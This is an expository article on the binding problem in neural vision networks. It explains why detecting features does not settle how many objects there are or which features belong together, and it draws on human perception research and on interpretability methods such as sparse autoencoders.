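# Object instances and binding in neural vision: why detecting a feature does not tell you how many objects there are

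## Features, objects and instances: the background

The binding problem in vision is the problem of representing which properties, and which parts of an image, belong to the same object. It arises for both brains and artificial neural networks. Suppose that a network trained to recognise the contents of photographs has a unit whose output rises whenever a dog is in view, and that this unit is strongly active for a photograph of three dogs on a lawn. The output is good evidence that the photograph very probably contains a dog. But it might have been just as high for one dog, and it doesn't show which patches of fur belong to which dog, or whether the brown dog is the one with the red collar.

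Interpretability research, the study of what the internal parts of a network represent, has found many units of this kind. We need a few terms to discuss what they reveal about objects. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as red, furry or dog, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers its units output for a given image). A *feature detector* is a neuron, channel or learned direction whose activation rises when its feature is in view. An *instance* is one particular object, as distinct from its category, so two identical cars are two instances. A *presence code* is a representation that records which features occur in an image, but not which object has them or how often they occur. The dog unit's output, taken alone, is a presence code.

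Psychologists use "feature" more narrowly. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) use the word only for a value on a dimension that the visual system analyses separately. Red, for example, is a feature on the dimension of colour. "Dog" is a feature only in the wider sense, because people recognise a dog from many such values together.

### How a vision network represents an image

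A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which computes its activations from those of the layer below. The weights, the multipliers that connect one layer to the next, stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with every image.

In a convolutional network, the standard design for vision through most of the 2010s, the layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, which the network applies at every position of the image, multiplying the values under the grid by the weights and adding up the products. The result is a *feature map*, a grid of activations that are high wherever the image matches the filter. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The dog unit of such a network is typically one whole map, or channel, in a late layer. If the three dogs stand well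 apart, the map has three separate regions of high activation, which a person can count. If the dogs overlap, the regions merge.

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, so that an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. This vector, which the network updates from layer to layer, is the *patch token*. Much of the updating comes from *self-attention*, an operation that mixes information between tokens. From each token i the layer computes a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The weight of token j in the update of token i is then

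a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer computes the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j and, after a further linear step, adds the result to token i. The weights for each token add up to one, and they depend on the image. A patch on a dog's tail can therefore draw on a patch on its nose, at the other side of the picture, whereas one convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions, with the same weights every time.

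This difference matters for binding. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) attributes the binding problem to the fact that an ordinary network's architecture and weights largely fix how information flows through it, while the right way to combine information depends on the objects in the picture. Self-attention loosens that restriction, but the weights a network learns do not necessarily group patches by object.

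Many tasks require one answer for the whole image, so the network has to reduce a grid to something smaller. *Pooling* combines the activations at all positions by taking their maximum, sum or average. Suppose each of the three dogs produces an activation of 1 in ten cells of a 14 × 14 dog map, and the other cells are 0. The maximum is 1, the sum is 30 and the average is about 0.15. One dog close to the camera, filling thirty cells, produces the same three numbers. Many vision transformers instead have a *summary token*, often written [CLS], which is an extra vector that corresponds to no patch and gathers information from the patch tokens through attention. It has to represent the whole image but is only as long as a single patch token.

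To find out what such a vector contains, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a frozen network's activations as input. For example, they might record the summary token for several thousand photographs, train a classifier to predict the number of dogs from it, and test the classifier on new photographs. A high score means that the count can be recovered from the vector, but it does not show whether the network uses the count. A low score may mean only that the probe was too simple. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can use *activation patching*, in which they replace part of the activations for one image with those from another and check whether the network's output changes.

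### What "is there a dog?" leaves open

Three questions remain after the dog unit has fired: how many dogs there are, which patches belong to the same dog, and which dog is brown and which has the red collar. Counting the dogs takes *individuation*, the representation of objects as separate items that one can count or track. Matching patches to dogs is grouping, and matching features such as color to dogs is feature binding. Both are forms of *binding*, which means representing which features or image patches belong to the same object.

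Detecting a category, separating its instances, counting them and binding attributes to them are different tasks, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. A program that labels every pixel as "dog" or "not dog" may find every dog pixel and still return a single region where two dogs overlap. Some crowd-counting networks estimate how many people there are per unit of area and add up the estimates, which can give a good total although the network never assigns a pixel to a particular person. A segmentation program that outlines each dog separately, without labels, groups the pixels correctly but doesn't identify the dogs' attributes. If a second program supplies the list "brown, white, red collar, blue collar", the combined system may still assign the collars to the wrong dogs.

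Features can be combined correctly without any representation of an object. Quilty-Dunn's philosophical paper *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals* uses pictures as an example. A picture of a marble cylinder beside a wooden cube differs from a picture of a wooden cylinder beside a marble cube. Each picture keeps texture and shape together because the same part of it carries both, but it contains no separate symbol for the cylinder. Feature maps and patch tokens are similar. If the token for one patch encodes both "brown" and "fur", the network has tied the two features to a place. Tying them to a particular dog requires more, since the dog covers many patches and a neighbouring dog may also be brown.

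Definitions of "object" vary. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, use a physical test in which an object is whatever moves together when you pull on part of it. This test works for a dog, but Greff and colleagues argue that what counts as an object varies with context and task, and is hard to define even for a tree, a hole or a river. A dog's collar could be treated as part of the dog or as a separate object, and any object count or grouping score depends on that choice.

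### The problem in human vision

According to Greff and colleagues, Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, pointed out a simple form of the binding problem in 1961. They illustrate it with a network that has separate units for colours and shapes. A red apple next to a green pear activates the same units as a green apple next to a red pear. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg stated the problem for the brain in general. A set of active neurons does not by itself represent a scene with several objects, because something else must mark which neurons belong together. He suggested that the timing of their firing could do this.

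Treisman and Gelade studied the problem through behaviour. In their feature integration theory, the visual system registers features early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once, then combines them into objects only where attention is directed, one location at a time. The theory predicts that searching for a single feature takes about the same time however many items are displayed, while searching for a combination of features takes longer with each added item.

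Their first experiment tested this on six people, who searched cards bearing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its shape with half the distractors and its colour with the other half, so only the combination identifies it. In the other, the target was any blue letter or any S. Search times for the green T rose linearly with the number of letters, consistent with people checking one letter at a time at about 60 milliseconds each. For the blue letter or the S, each additional letter added about 3 milliseconds when the target was present. The slope for the green T when it was present was 0.43 of the slope when it was absent, close to the half expected if people stop searching once they find it.

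If attention binds features into objects, people who cannot attend to each item should sometimes combine features from different items. Treisman and Schmidt set out to produce such errors in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982). Smith (1998), in *The Priming of Visual Feature Integration and Illusory Conjunctions*, describes their first experiment. Participants very briefly saw a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. Their main task involved the digits, which kept their attention spread out, and they then reported any coloured letters they felt sure of having seen. If the card showed a green T, a blue S and a yellow X, reporting a "blue T" was a conjunction error, because both features were on the card but on different letters. Reporting a "brown T" was a feature error, because nothing on the card was brown.

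Conjunction errors alone prove little, because a person who misreads or guesses a colour will sometimes pick one that belongs to a neighbouring letter. Treisman and Schmidt estimated how often this should happen with displays drawn from five letters and five colours. Someone who gets one feature of a blue S wrong can pick any of four other colours or four other letters. Two of those colours and two of those letters appear elsewhere on the card, so there are four possible conjunction errors. The other two colours and two letters give four possible feature errors. Misreading and guessing should therefore produce the two kinds equally often. Participants made significantly more conjunction errors than feature errors, and Treisman and Schmidt attributed the excess to illusory conjunctions, in which the visual system registers features correctly but combines them wrongly. Illusory conjunctions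 are the human model for what the literature on artificial networks calls *binding errors*, in which one object's feature is assigned to another.

The role of attention in these errors is less well established than the errors themselves. Treisman and Schmidt found that the excess disappeared when people no longer had to report the digits, but they also changed other things, including how long the display lasted. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, removed these confounds and found more conjunction errors than feature errors whether or not attention was under load. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that most recorded illusory conjunctions involve items so close together that they interfere with each other's perception, an effect known as crowding. Errors between distant items do occur, though under narrower conditions. In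 one of Henderson and McClelland's experiments, these errors became rarer but did not vanish when people reported the coloured letter before the digits, so fading memory cannot be the whole explanation.

Brain damage can make such errors part of daily life. People with Bálint's syndrome, which follows damage to the parietal lobes on both sides, tend to see one object at a time and to lose track of where things are. *Seeing without a Scene*, a 2024 neurological paper, describes a patient who saw either a comb or a pipe, but never both, when a doctor held one behind the other. Shown an opaque yellow water pitcher, she said it looked like a "pitcher of lemonade". She had the shape and the colour right but did not see the yellow as the colour of the pitcher itself. Another patient, RM, experienced frequent illusory conjunctions and, according to *A world unglued*, was also very poor at reporting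 the positions of items on a screen. We would expect these two problems to occur together if the brain joins features by their shared location.

Attention to a location explains how features are combined at a given moment, but not how a dog is seen as the same dog as it runs behind a tree. To explain this, Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed *object files* in 1992. An object file is a temporary record of one particular object that collects its features and links its successive states. It is separate from the long-term knowledge that lets a person recognise dogs in general. An object file can persist while its contents change. Peters and Kriegeskorte cite the "tunnel effect", in which an object passes behind a screen and comes out with a different colour, or even as a different kind of thing, and viewers may still see it as one object because its path is continuous. People can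 maintain only a few object files at once, a limit that some researchers connect with the ease of counting up to about four things at a glance. Some artificial networks use a similar idea when they reserve each of a small set of vectors, called slots, for one object.

Experiments on people also show that individuation and feature binding are separable. In *Binding and Type-Token Problems in Human Vision* (1990), Kanwisher flashed four letters or four colour patches and asked people to report the two in marked positions. When the marks appeared before the display, people who got the first letter right also got the second right 60% of the time if it was a different letter, and 41% if it was the same one. For colours the figures were 49% and 24%. Kanwisher calls this repetition blindness, and thinks people recognise the second item as a type without registering it as a further instance. Poor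 recognition of repeated items is an unlikely cause, because in a related task, where people only had to name the last word of a rapid list, an earlier appearance of that word helped them. The effect all but vanished when the marks came after the display and the display lasted longer, which Kanwisher could not explain.

Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, found the reverse pattern, in which participants combined features wrongly but still got the number of items right. They searched for a plus sign among horizontal and vertical lines and then counted the items. If an illusory plus forms when a horizontal line fuses with a vertical one, two items become one, so the count should be too low. Counts did not drop on the trials where participants reported an illusory plus.

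Comparing artificial networks with human vision provides terms for what the networks may be missing, although the two need not fail in the same places and the comparison can mislead in both directions. Peters and Kriegeskorte distinguish "stuff", which a visual system represents by summary statistics such as texture, from "things", which it picks out one by one. In 2021 they concluded that feedforward convolutional networks, which pass information in one direction from image to label, can match people at labelling objects and yet represent things as stuff.

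## Why a list of present features does not fix the objects

Interpretability methods often produce something close to a list of an image's features, such as red, blue, square and circle, each with a strength. Even a complete and correct list will fit more than one picture, because different sets of objects can have the same features between them.

### What a sum of feature vectors loses

Many interpretability researchers work with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network encodes an input as a sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

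x = Σ_i a_i v_i,

where x is the activation vector, v_i is a vector of length one that stands for feature i, and a_i is the strength of that feature in the input. A network can represent more features than it has units, provided that only a few are present at once and their vectors are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of x with v_i is then roughly a_i, so a researcher can read the list of features back from the activations.

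Now take a picture of a red square and a blue circle, and suppose that every feature in it has strength 1. The square contributes v_red + v_square and the circle contributes v_blue + v_circle, so

x = (v_red + v_square) + (v_blue + v_circle).

For a picture of a blue square and a red circle, the sum is

x′ = (v_blue + v_square) + (v_red + v_circle).

The brackets mark which object each feature came from, but a sum does not depend on its brackets or its order, so x = x′. Any later layer or probe that receives only x must therefore give the same answer for both pictures. More training, a more powerful probe, or better feature detectors won't help.

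The proof assumes that v_red is the same vector whichever object is red, and that the contributions of different objects add up. Adding positions to the list is not always enough to avoid the problem. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, von der Malsburg describes an example of Rosenblatt's with four units. One responds to a triangle anywhere, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. Suppose we add an output unit that should detect a square in the upper half, and make it fire when the "square" and "upper" units are both active. A triangle above a square activates all four units. The output unit then fires although the square is in the lower half, because the "upper" unit responds to either shape.

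Relations between objects raise the same difficulty. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a picture of two animals, a capybara and a duck, which a network encodes as the sum of one vector for each animal. The sum is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck. Adding a vector for "on top of" would not separate the two scenes, since both contain one animal on top of the other. The network has identified both animals correctly, but its representation does not record which one is on top.

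Trained networks need not match this idealised sum, even when they are trained only to detect which features are present. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained an image encoder only to report which attributes a scene contained, then tested how well a linear probe could predict the colour of a particular object in scenes with two objects. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two colours in the scene, so the encoder had kept slightly more information than a presence code would. A probe on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, scored 96%.

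Part of the explanation may be that such models represent a scene roughly as a sum of object vectors. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied the single vector that a model computes for a whole image. They estimated each object's vector by averaging over all the scenes that contained it, then added these vectors to reconstruct the vector of each scene. For images, the sums accounted for 75% to 88% of the variance, depending on the model, the dataset and the method of estimation. A sum of object vectors preserves the pairing of colour and shape as long as the vector for "red square" differs from v_red + v_square. If the two were equal, the swap would again leave the sum unchanged. Uselis and colleagues find that object vectors are themselves roughly sums of feature vectors, so the information about pairing has to lie in the difference between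 an object's vector and the sum of its feature vectors.

### How many scenes fit one list

We can count how many sets of colour-shape combinations are consistent with a list of features. Suppose a grid has a row for each colour and a column for each shape, and a cell is ticked if the scene contains at least one object with that colour and shape. Two colours and two shapes give four cells, and so 16 possible grids. If the list contains both colours and both shapes, every row and every column must have at least one tick. Seven grids meet this condition: the two with ticks only on one diagonal, the four with three ticks, and the one with all four.

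The number grows quickly. With three colours and three shapes, all present, 265 grids fit the list, and with four of each, 41,503 do. The general formula, which appears in OEIS's *A048291*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, is

a(n) = Σ_k (−1)^k C(n, k) (2^(n−k) − 1)^n,

where k runs from 0 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first term, (2^n − 1)^n, counts the grids in which every colour occurs with at least one shape, since each of the n rows can have any pattern of ticks except the empty one. Some of these grids leave a shape out altogether, and the remaining terms correct for that. For n = 2 the formula gives 9 − 2 = 7, where the two excluded grids contain only squares or only circles. For n = 3 it gives 343 − 81 + 3 = 265.

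A longer list of features still leaves the objects undetermined. With two colours and two shapes, learning that all four features are present rules out 9 of the 16 possible grids, or 56%. With four of each, learning that all eight are present rules out only 37% of the 65,536 possible grids. Adding more attributes also increases the ambiguity. If two objects differ in colour, shape, size and texture, their eight features can be combined into two objects in eight ways.

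Suppose we also know that the scene contains exactly four objects. With four colours and four shapes all present, each colour must go with a different shape, which cuts the 41,503 possibilities to 24. So even an exact count of the objects doesn't determine which colour goes with which shape. Knowing how often each feature occurs isn't enough either, because a scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same four features, once each, as a scene with a blue square and a red circle.

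A grid with the right ticks still leaves the number of objects open. A tick for "red square" fits one red square, two identical ones, or fifty, so if objects can repeat, an unlimited number of scenes fit the same list. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an information measure for the pairing of features, not the number of objects. The measure separates what a representation encodes about how features are paired from what it encodes about which features are present.

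### Number, size and contrast in one total

After pooling, two cats may not produce more "cat" activation than one, even in real networks, where activations are graded. In the earlier dog maps, for example, three small dogs and one large one gave the same maximum, sum and average. The invented numbers below vary contrast as well as size, for a "cat" map with 100 cells in which every cell outside a cat is zero.

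| Picture | Active cells | Activation per cell | Maximum | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large cat | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Two small cats | 10 + 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| One small cat | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Two small cats in shade | 10 + 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.09 |

The maximum is the same for the first three pictures and depends only on the clearest patch of cat. The sum is higher for two small cats than for one when everything else is equal. But it also rises with the size of the cat, with contrast, and with how closely the cat resembles those in the training data, and we can't tell from the total which of these is responsible. One small, well-lit cat gives the same sum as two in shade. On a map of fixed size, the average is the sum divided by a constant, so it adds no information.

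*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows exactly what maximum, average and sum pooling can preserve. The paper is about networks that process graphs, but its results apply to pooling over any collection of items. Taking the maximum preserves only the set of distinct items. Averaging preserves their proportions, so one cat and one dog give the same result as five cats and five dogs. A sum can preserve the whole collection, including repeats, if the network first gives each kind of item a suitable code. For example, if each cat counts as 1 and each dog as 10, a total of 23 means two dogs and three cats, as long as there are never more than nine of either.

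This guarantees that a suitable code exists, but not that training will find one. The paper also proves that the simplest kind of layer, which multiplies each item by weights and sets negative results to zero, cannot tell certain collections apart whatever its weights are. For example, it cannot distinguish five items of strength 1 from two items of strengths 2 and 3, because both collections add up to 5 and the layer scales both totals equally. Most importantly, a vision network pools patches, so even a sum that preserved all of them might show only that the image contains twenty patches of cat, which could belong to one cat or two.

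Attention can also lose the number of objects. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, compare a picture of one cat with a picture of two copies of it side by side. An object detector finds one cat in the first and two in the second, all with the same feature vector. Because attention weights add up to one, the single cat gets a weight of 1 and the two cats get 0.5 each, so the weighted sum is the same vector for both pictures. A vision transformer's summary token also gathers information with weights that add up to one, although the model's position codes would make the two copies' vectors slightly different.

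One way to preserve the count is to drop the requirement that the weights add up to one, so that ten cats produce a vector ten times as long as one cat does. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical because neural networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs, and a classifier would have to learn that a joint increase in all features means a higher count. They cite an earlier experiment in which removing this constraint did not improve counting.

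Summing the activations gives the number of cats if each cat's activations add up to 1, whatever its size. The large cat would then have 20 cells at 0.05, for a total of 1, and the two small cats would each have 10 cells at 0.1, for a combined total of 2. Crowd-counting networks learn such maps, called density maps. To produce one, a network has to set each cell's value according to the size of the object the cell lies in, so it has to extract something about the extent of objects before it sums the cells.

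Without pooling, the network keeps the positions but still doesn't group the cells into objects. The large cat activates 20 cells, and the network needs some way of treating them as one cat. Counting connected regions of high activation goes wrong when cats overlap, or when a cat stands behind a post and forms two regions. Counting peaks goes wrong if the head and the tail each produce one. Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for the same cat, so adding up boxes counts it more than once. Simply deleting overlapping boxes may remove the box for a second cat sitting in front of the first.

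Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel by category, does not separate the objects either. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) contrasts it with instance segmentation, which would give each of three cyclists in a photograph a different label.

### What can supply the missing information, and at what cost

One solution is to have a unit for each combination of features, so that "red square" has its own detector and the swapped scene activates different units. But the number of units grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten values on each of four attributes take 40 units if each value has its own unit, and 10,000 if each combination does. With a fifth attribute, the figures are 50 and 100,000. Von der Malsburg concludes that all neurons respond to combinations, but that there can never be enough neurons for all combinations. Greff and colleagues describe a subtler problem.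 If every object has its own specific features, objects lack a common format, which makes it difficult to compare a red square with a red circle and find that they share a colour. A unit for "red square" also does not show how many red squares there are.

A network could avoid storing every combination by computing the code for "red square" from the codes for "red" and "square" with a rule other than simple addition. Uselis and colleagues found this in transformers trained from scratch on synthetic scenes with several objects. With enough varied training data, the models multiplied feature codes together and could handle combinations that were not in the training data. But in CLIP, the mapping from features to objects differed from one combination to the next, which comes close to memorising each object separately.

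Another solution is a tag that marks which object each feature belongs to. Wattenberg and Viégas show how a tag can work inside one vector. Let x be the sum of the first object's features and y the sum of the second's. Instead of storing x + y, the network stores

r = Ax + By,

where A and B are two different fixed matrices. If they are random rotations, the redness of the first object points along A v_red and the redness of the second along B v_red, two directions that are almost perpendicular. Taking the inner product of r with A v_red then measures whether the first object is red. But the vector now has to accommodate twice as many feature directions, and more with each further object, so the readings become noisier. Methods that search for features may also find the same concept several times, in what Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features. And the scheme needs something that decides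 which features go through A and which through B.

Position is the natural tag for binding features in an image, and feature maps and patch tokens already include it. Han and Sereno (2024), in *A spatial map*, report that networks with separate pathways for an object's identity and location do better at both tasks than networks with a single pathway. But when there are several objects, a two-pathway network without position tags may fail to match each identity to its location. Han and Sereno see a map of the visual field as a way to constrain the matching.

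Position has drawbacks as a tag. Greff and colleagues note that if each location holds its own description, a moving object changes places in the representation, which makes it hard to track. The approach works best for objects that are well separated and about as large as the area one location covers. Using position also conflicts with recognition, because a network should recognise a cat wherever it sits. Von der Malsburg traces the binding problem to how networks achieve this. They make each feature independent of position separately, which discards the information about which features were next to each other.

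Other kinds of tags, such as the timing of a unit's activity, do not depend on location, but they are hard to use when objects share a feature. If a network has one unit for "red" and the scene contains two red objects, that unit would need two tags at once.

The network can also keep a separate vector, or slot, for each object. This prevents the swap, because red and square go into one vector and blue and circle into another, and nothing adds them together. It can also represent two identical cars, as two vectors with the same content. Filling the slots is harder. Greff and colleagues explain that if all slots work in the same way, what goes into one must depend on what goes into the others, or they would all take up the same content. Having one slot per category would make the assignment easier, but two dogs would then have to share a slot. The number of slots is also typically fixed in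 advance, although Greff and colleagues think a few may be enough, since human working memory holds only about three to nine items.

Finally, a system can process one object at a time. If only the red square is active, "red" and "square" must belong together. The review *Visual attention* describes this effect in V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual pathway. When two objects are in the part of the visual field that a V4 neuron responds to, and a monkey is searching for one of them, the neuron responds as though the other weren't there. Processing objects in sequence takes time, and the system must select the next object and remember which ones it has already processed. Greff and colleagues add that when a network represents objects one after another, its later stages can't use them all at once, which makes comparing them harder.

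A system can combine several of these solutions. Roelfsema thinks the brain binds familiar combinations of features quickly and automatically, using neurons dedicated to them, and handles everything else with a slower, more flexible grouping process. Von der Malsburg suggests that the brain may use flexible binding mainly for new situations and build dedicated circuits for combinations that prove useful in the long run.

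### Do natural scenes need explicit binding?

If familiar combinations usually settle which features belong together, the binding problem may hardly arise outside the laboratory. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, go further and argue that it may be an artefact of theory. They dispute the traditional view that the brain processes colour, shape and motion in separate areas and then has to join them. They cite recordings in which individual neurons respond to several features at once. They also report their own study of more than 300 stroke patients, which tested eight visual features, including colour, shape and motion, and found no consistent link between impairments in any of them and damage to particular areas. They add that artificial networks recognise objects without ever separating the features.

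Scholte and de Haan also argue that features in natural scenes are correlated. In fruit and leaves, for example, certain colours go with certain textures. A visual system that has learned these regularities doesn't need to work out the pairing from scratch. They add that illusory conjunctions occur mainly when people glimpse arbitrary combinations, such as coloured letters, for which the regularities are no help.

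The summation argument does not assume that features are represented in separate places, so the evidence about brain areas does not affect it. Feature vectors typically spread over many units, so each unit responds to many features, but adding the responses still loses the pairing. Suppose a unit responds with 2 to red, 1 to blue, 3 to a square and 1 to a circle, and adds up its responses to whatever is in view. A red square and a blue circle give 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, and so do a blue square and a red circle. The two totals would be equal with any other numbers too. They differ only if the unit does something other than add, for example if it responds with an extra 2 when red and square occur together in one place. Neurons that respond to several features therefore also have to respond to the combination, which makes them the combination units of the previous section. Scholte and de Haan expect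 the number of such units to stay manageable because natural scenes contain only some of the possible combinations.

Natural correlations between features help with some lists. If an image contains yellow, red, a banana and an apple, the yellow almost certainly belongs to the banana. Correlations help much less with objects that come in many colours, such as cups, cars and shirts. If two people are standing together and one has a blue shirt, knowing what people generally look like doesn't tell you which one. Correlations also don't tell you how many objects there are, because fur, a tail and a wet nose reliably occur together whether a picture shows one dog or four.

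Errors with unusual combinations cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. Roelfsema gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, which sometimes produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe when asked for a blue zebra, a green tree and a red giraffe. Roelfsema takes this as a binding error, but Scholte and de Haan could reply that blue zebras are unfamiliar. A better test would use equally ordinary combinations, such as a white cup beside a blue bowl.

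The two sides have since moved closer together. In *Beyond binding*, their reply to Roelfsema and Serre, Scholte and de Haan (2026) accept that explicit binding is necessary when regularities don't settle which features go together, or when the task is to judge a relation. One of their examples is deciding whose hand is visible in a photograph of several people. They still maintain that the brain can read many feature combinations directly from its first, fast response to an image, and that it uses attention and grouping only when this is not enough.

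The remaining dispute is largely about how often a list of present features isn't enough, and photographs of everyday scenes suggest that repeated objects, at least, are common. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced a large collection of labelled photographs of objects in their usual surroundings, reports an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 instances per image, so an average image has more than four objects that repeat a category already present. Crowds and full bookshelves may raise this average considerably, and the collectors deliberately looked for photographs with several objects in context. ImageNet, on which much of the success of image recognition rests, averages fewer than two categories and fewer than three instances per image. A network can do well on such pictures while rarely having to tell one object's features from another's.

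## What catalogues of features show and hide

Interpretability researchers label a unit by finding what activates it, and they collect the labels in catalogues that can have tens of thousands of entries. A label such as "dog" could mean that the image contains a dog somewhere, a dog at a particular location, or a certain number of dogs. Which of these meanings is justified depends on how the researchers arrived at the label.

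### Top-activating images and labelled regions

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through a network, pick out the ones that activate a unit most strongly, and see what they have in common. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a version that counts a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images show the same thing. They applied it to AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit met this criterion for monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of its top 60 images. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the collection, and 72 monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more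 than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else, partly because monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the collection.

A very high activation of this unit is therefore good evidence that a monarch is present, but a low one does not rule a monarch out. The unit's layer has no positions, so the activation cannot show where the butterfly is. Each of the top images contains a butterfly, but they do not show how the unit would have responded to a second one.

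*Network Dissection*, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds location. It uses about 60,000 images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of more than a thousand concepts, and compares these marks with the places where a unit is active. The score is the intersection over union,

IoU = (locations in both maps) / (locations in at least one map),

and a unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar. If a unit's active area and the labelled buses each cover 100 locations, an overlap of eight is enough. Gale and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring "bus" units in three networks and found that buses made up 0%, 27% and 53% of the 60 ImageNet photographs that activated them most. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single category, and a bus in the background of a street scene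 would count as a miss.

A high overlap score supports the claim that a feature is present at a particular location, at least on average, but it cannot show how many objects there are. The concept map, like semantic segmentation, marks every bus pixel the same way, so a unit gets the same score whether or not it separates two buses.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find features that no single unit stands for, researchers now often use *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained them on the patch tokens of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without captions. For a patch token x,

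f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry f_k(x) is the strength of feature k at this patch, and column k of W_dec is the direction that stands for it, so the two correspond to a_i and v_i in the sum of feature vectors described earlier. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k f_k(x),

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps most strengths at zero. The dictionaries of Stevens and colleagues hold 24,576 features, many times more than the numbers in a patch token.

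The autoencoder processes one patch at a time. Stevens and colleagues trained it on randomly sampled patches, and the objective does not depend on which patches came from the same image or the same dog. If the "dog" feature is active in ten patches, they may therefore show one dog or two. A patch token may also contain information about which object the patch belongs to, but the autoencoder can express that only as another property of that patch.

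Researchers usually name these features after the image patches that activate them most, which carries the risks already described. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro's skyline, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The nearest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

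They also tested features by changing them. They computed the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, altered one entry of f(x), reconstructed the token from the altered list, added e back, and compared a task network's outputs before and after. Suppressing a feature for sand or grass removed that material from a map of the scene and left the rest in place, and changing features for a bird's markings changed the predicted species. These results are much better evidence that the features matter to the network's categories than a set of example images would be. But the task networks returned categories, so the experiments could not show whether the model represented two birds as separate objects.

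Autoencoders trained on the summary token do not even record the location. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained classifiers on the features of such autoencoders. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.8% on ImageNet and from 62.2% to 63.4% on pencil sketches, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. They also tested whether features match groups in a hierarchy of categories, such as whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Of 491,520 features, 479 responded to more than 99% of the categories in some group, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions. A "whale" feature does well on this test by responding to every kind of whale, and the test treats a photograph of five whales the same as a photograph of one.

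*Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026), a blog post about a later DINO model, gives an informal example of how little a whole-image list of features determines about what an image shows. Jensen added a "corn kernels" feature to a "triumphal arch" feature and adjusted the pixels of an image until its vector matched the sum. The resulting picture is captioned "Kernel Arch", but the same two features would also fit an arch standing next to a pile of corn.

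### A feature can respond to something elsewhere in the image

Saying that a feature is present at a location assumes that an active patch token describes its own patch. But self-attention mixes information between patches, so a token in a late layer may be active because of something elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced each feature's activation in CLIP back to the image patches that contributed most to it. One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but the patches that caused the activation showed spilled pills. The feature became active only when the image contained both spilled pills and a frowning face.

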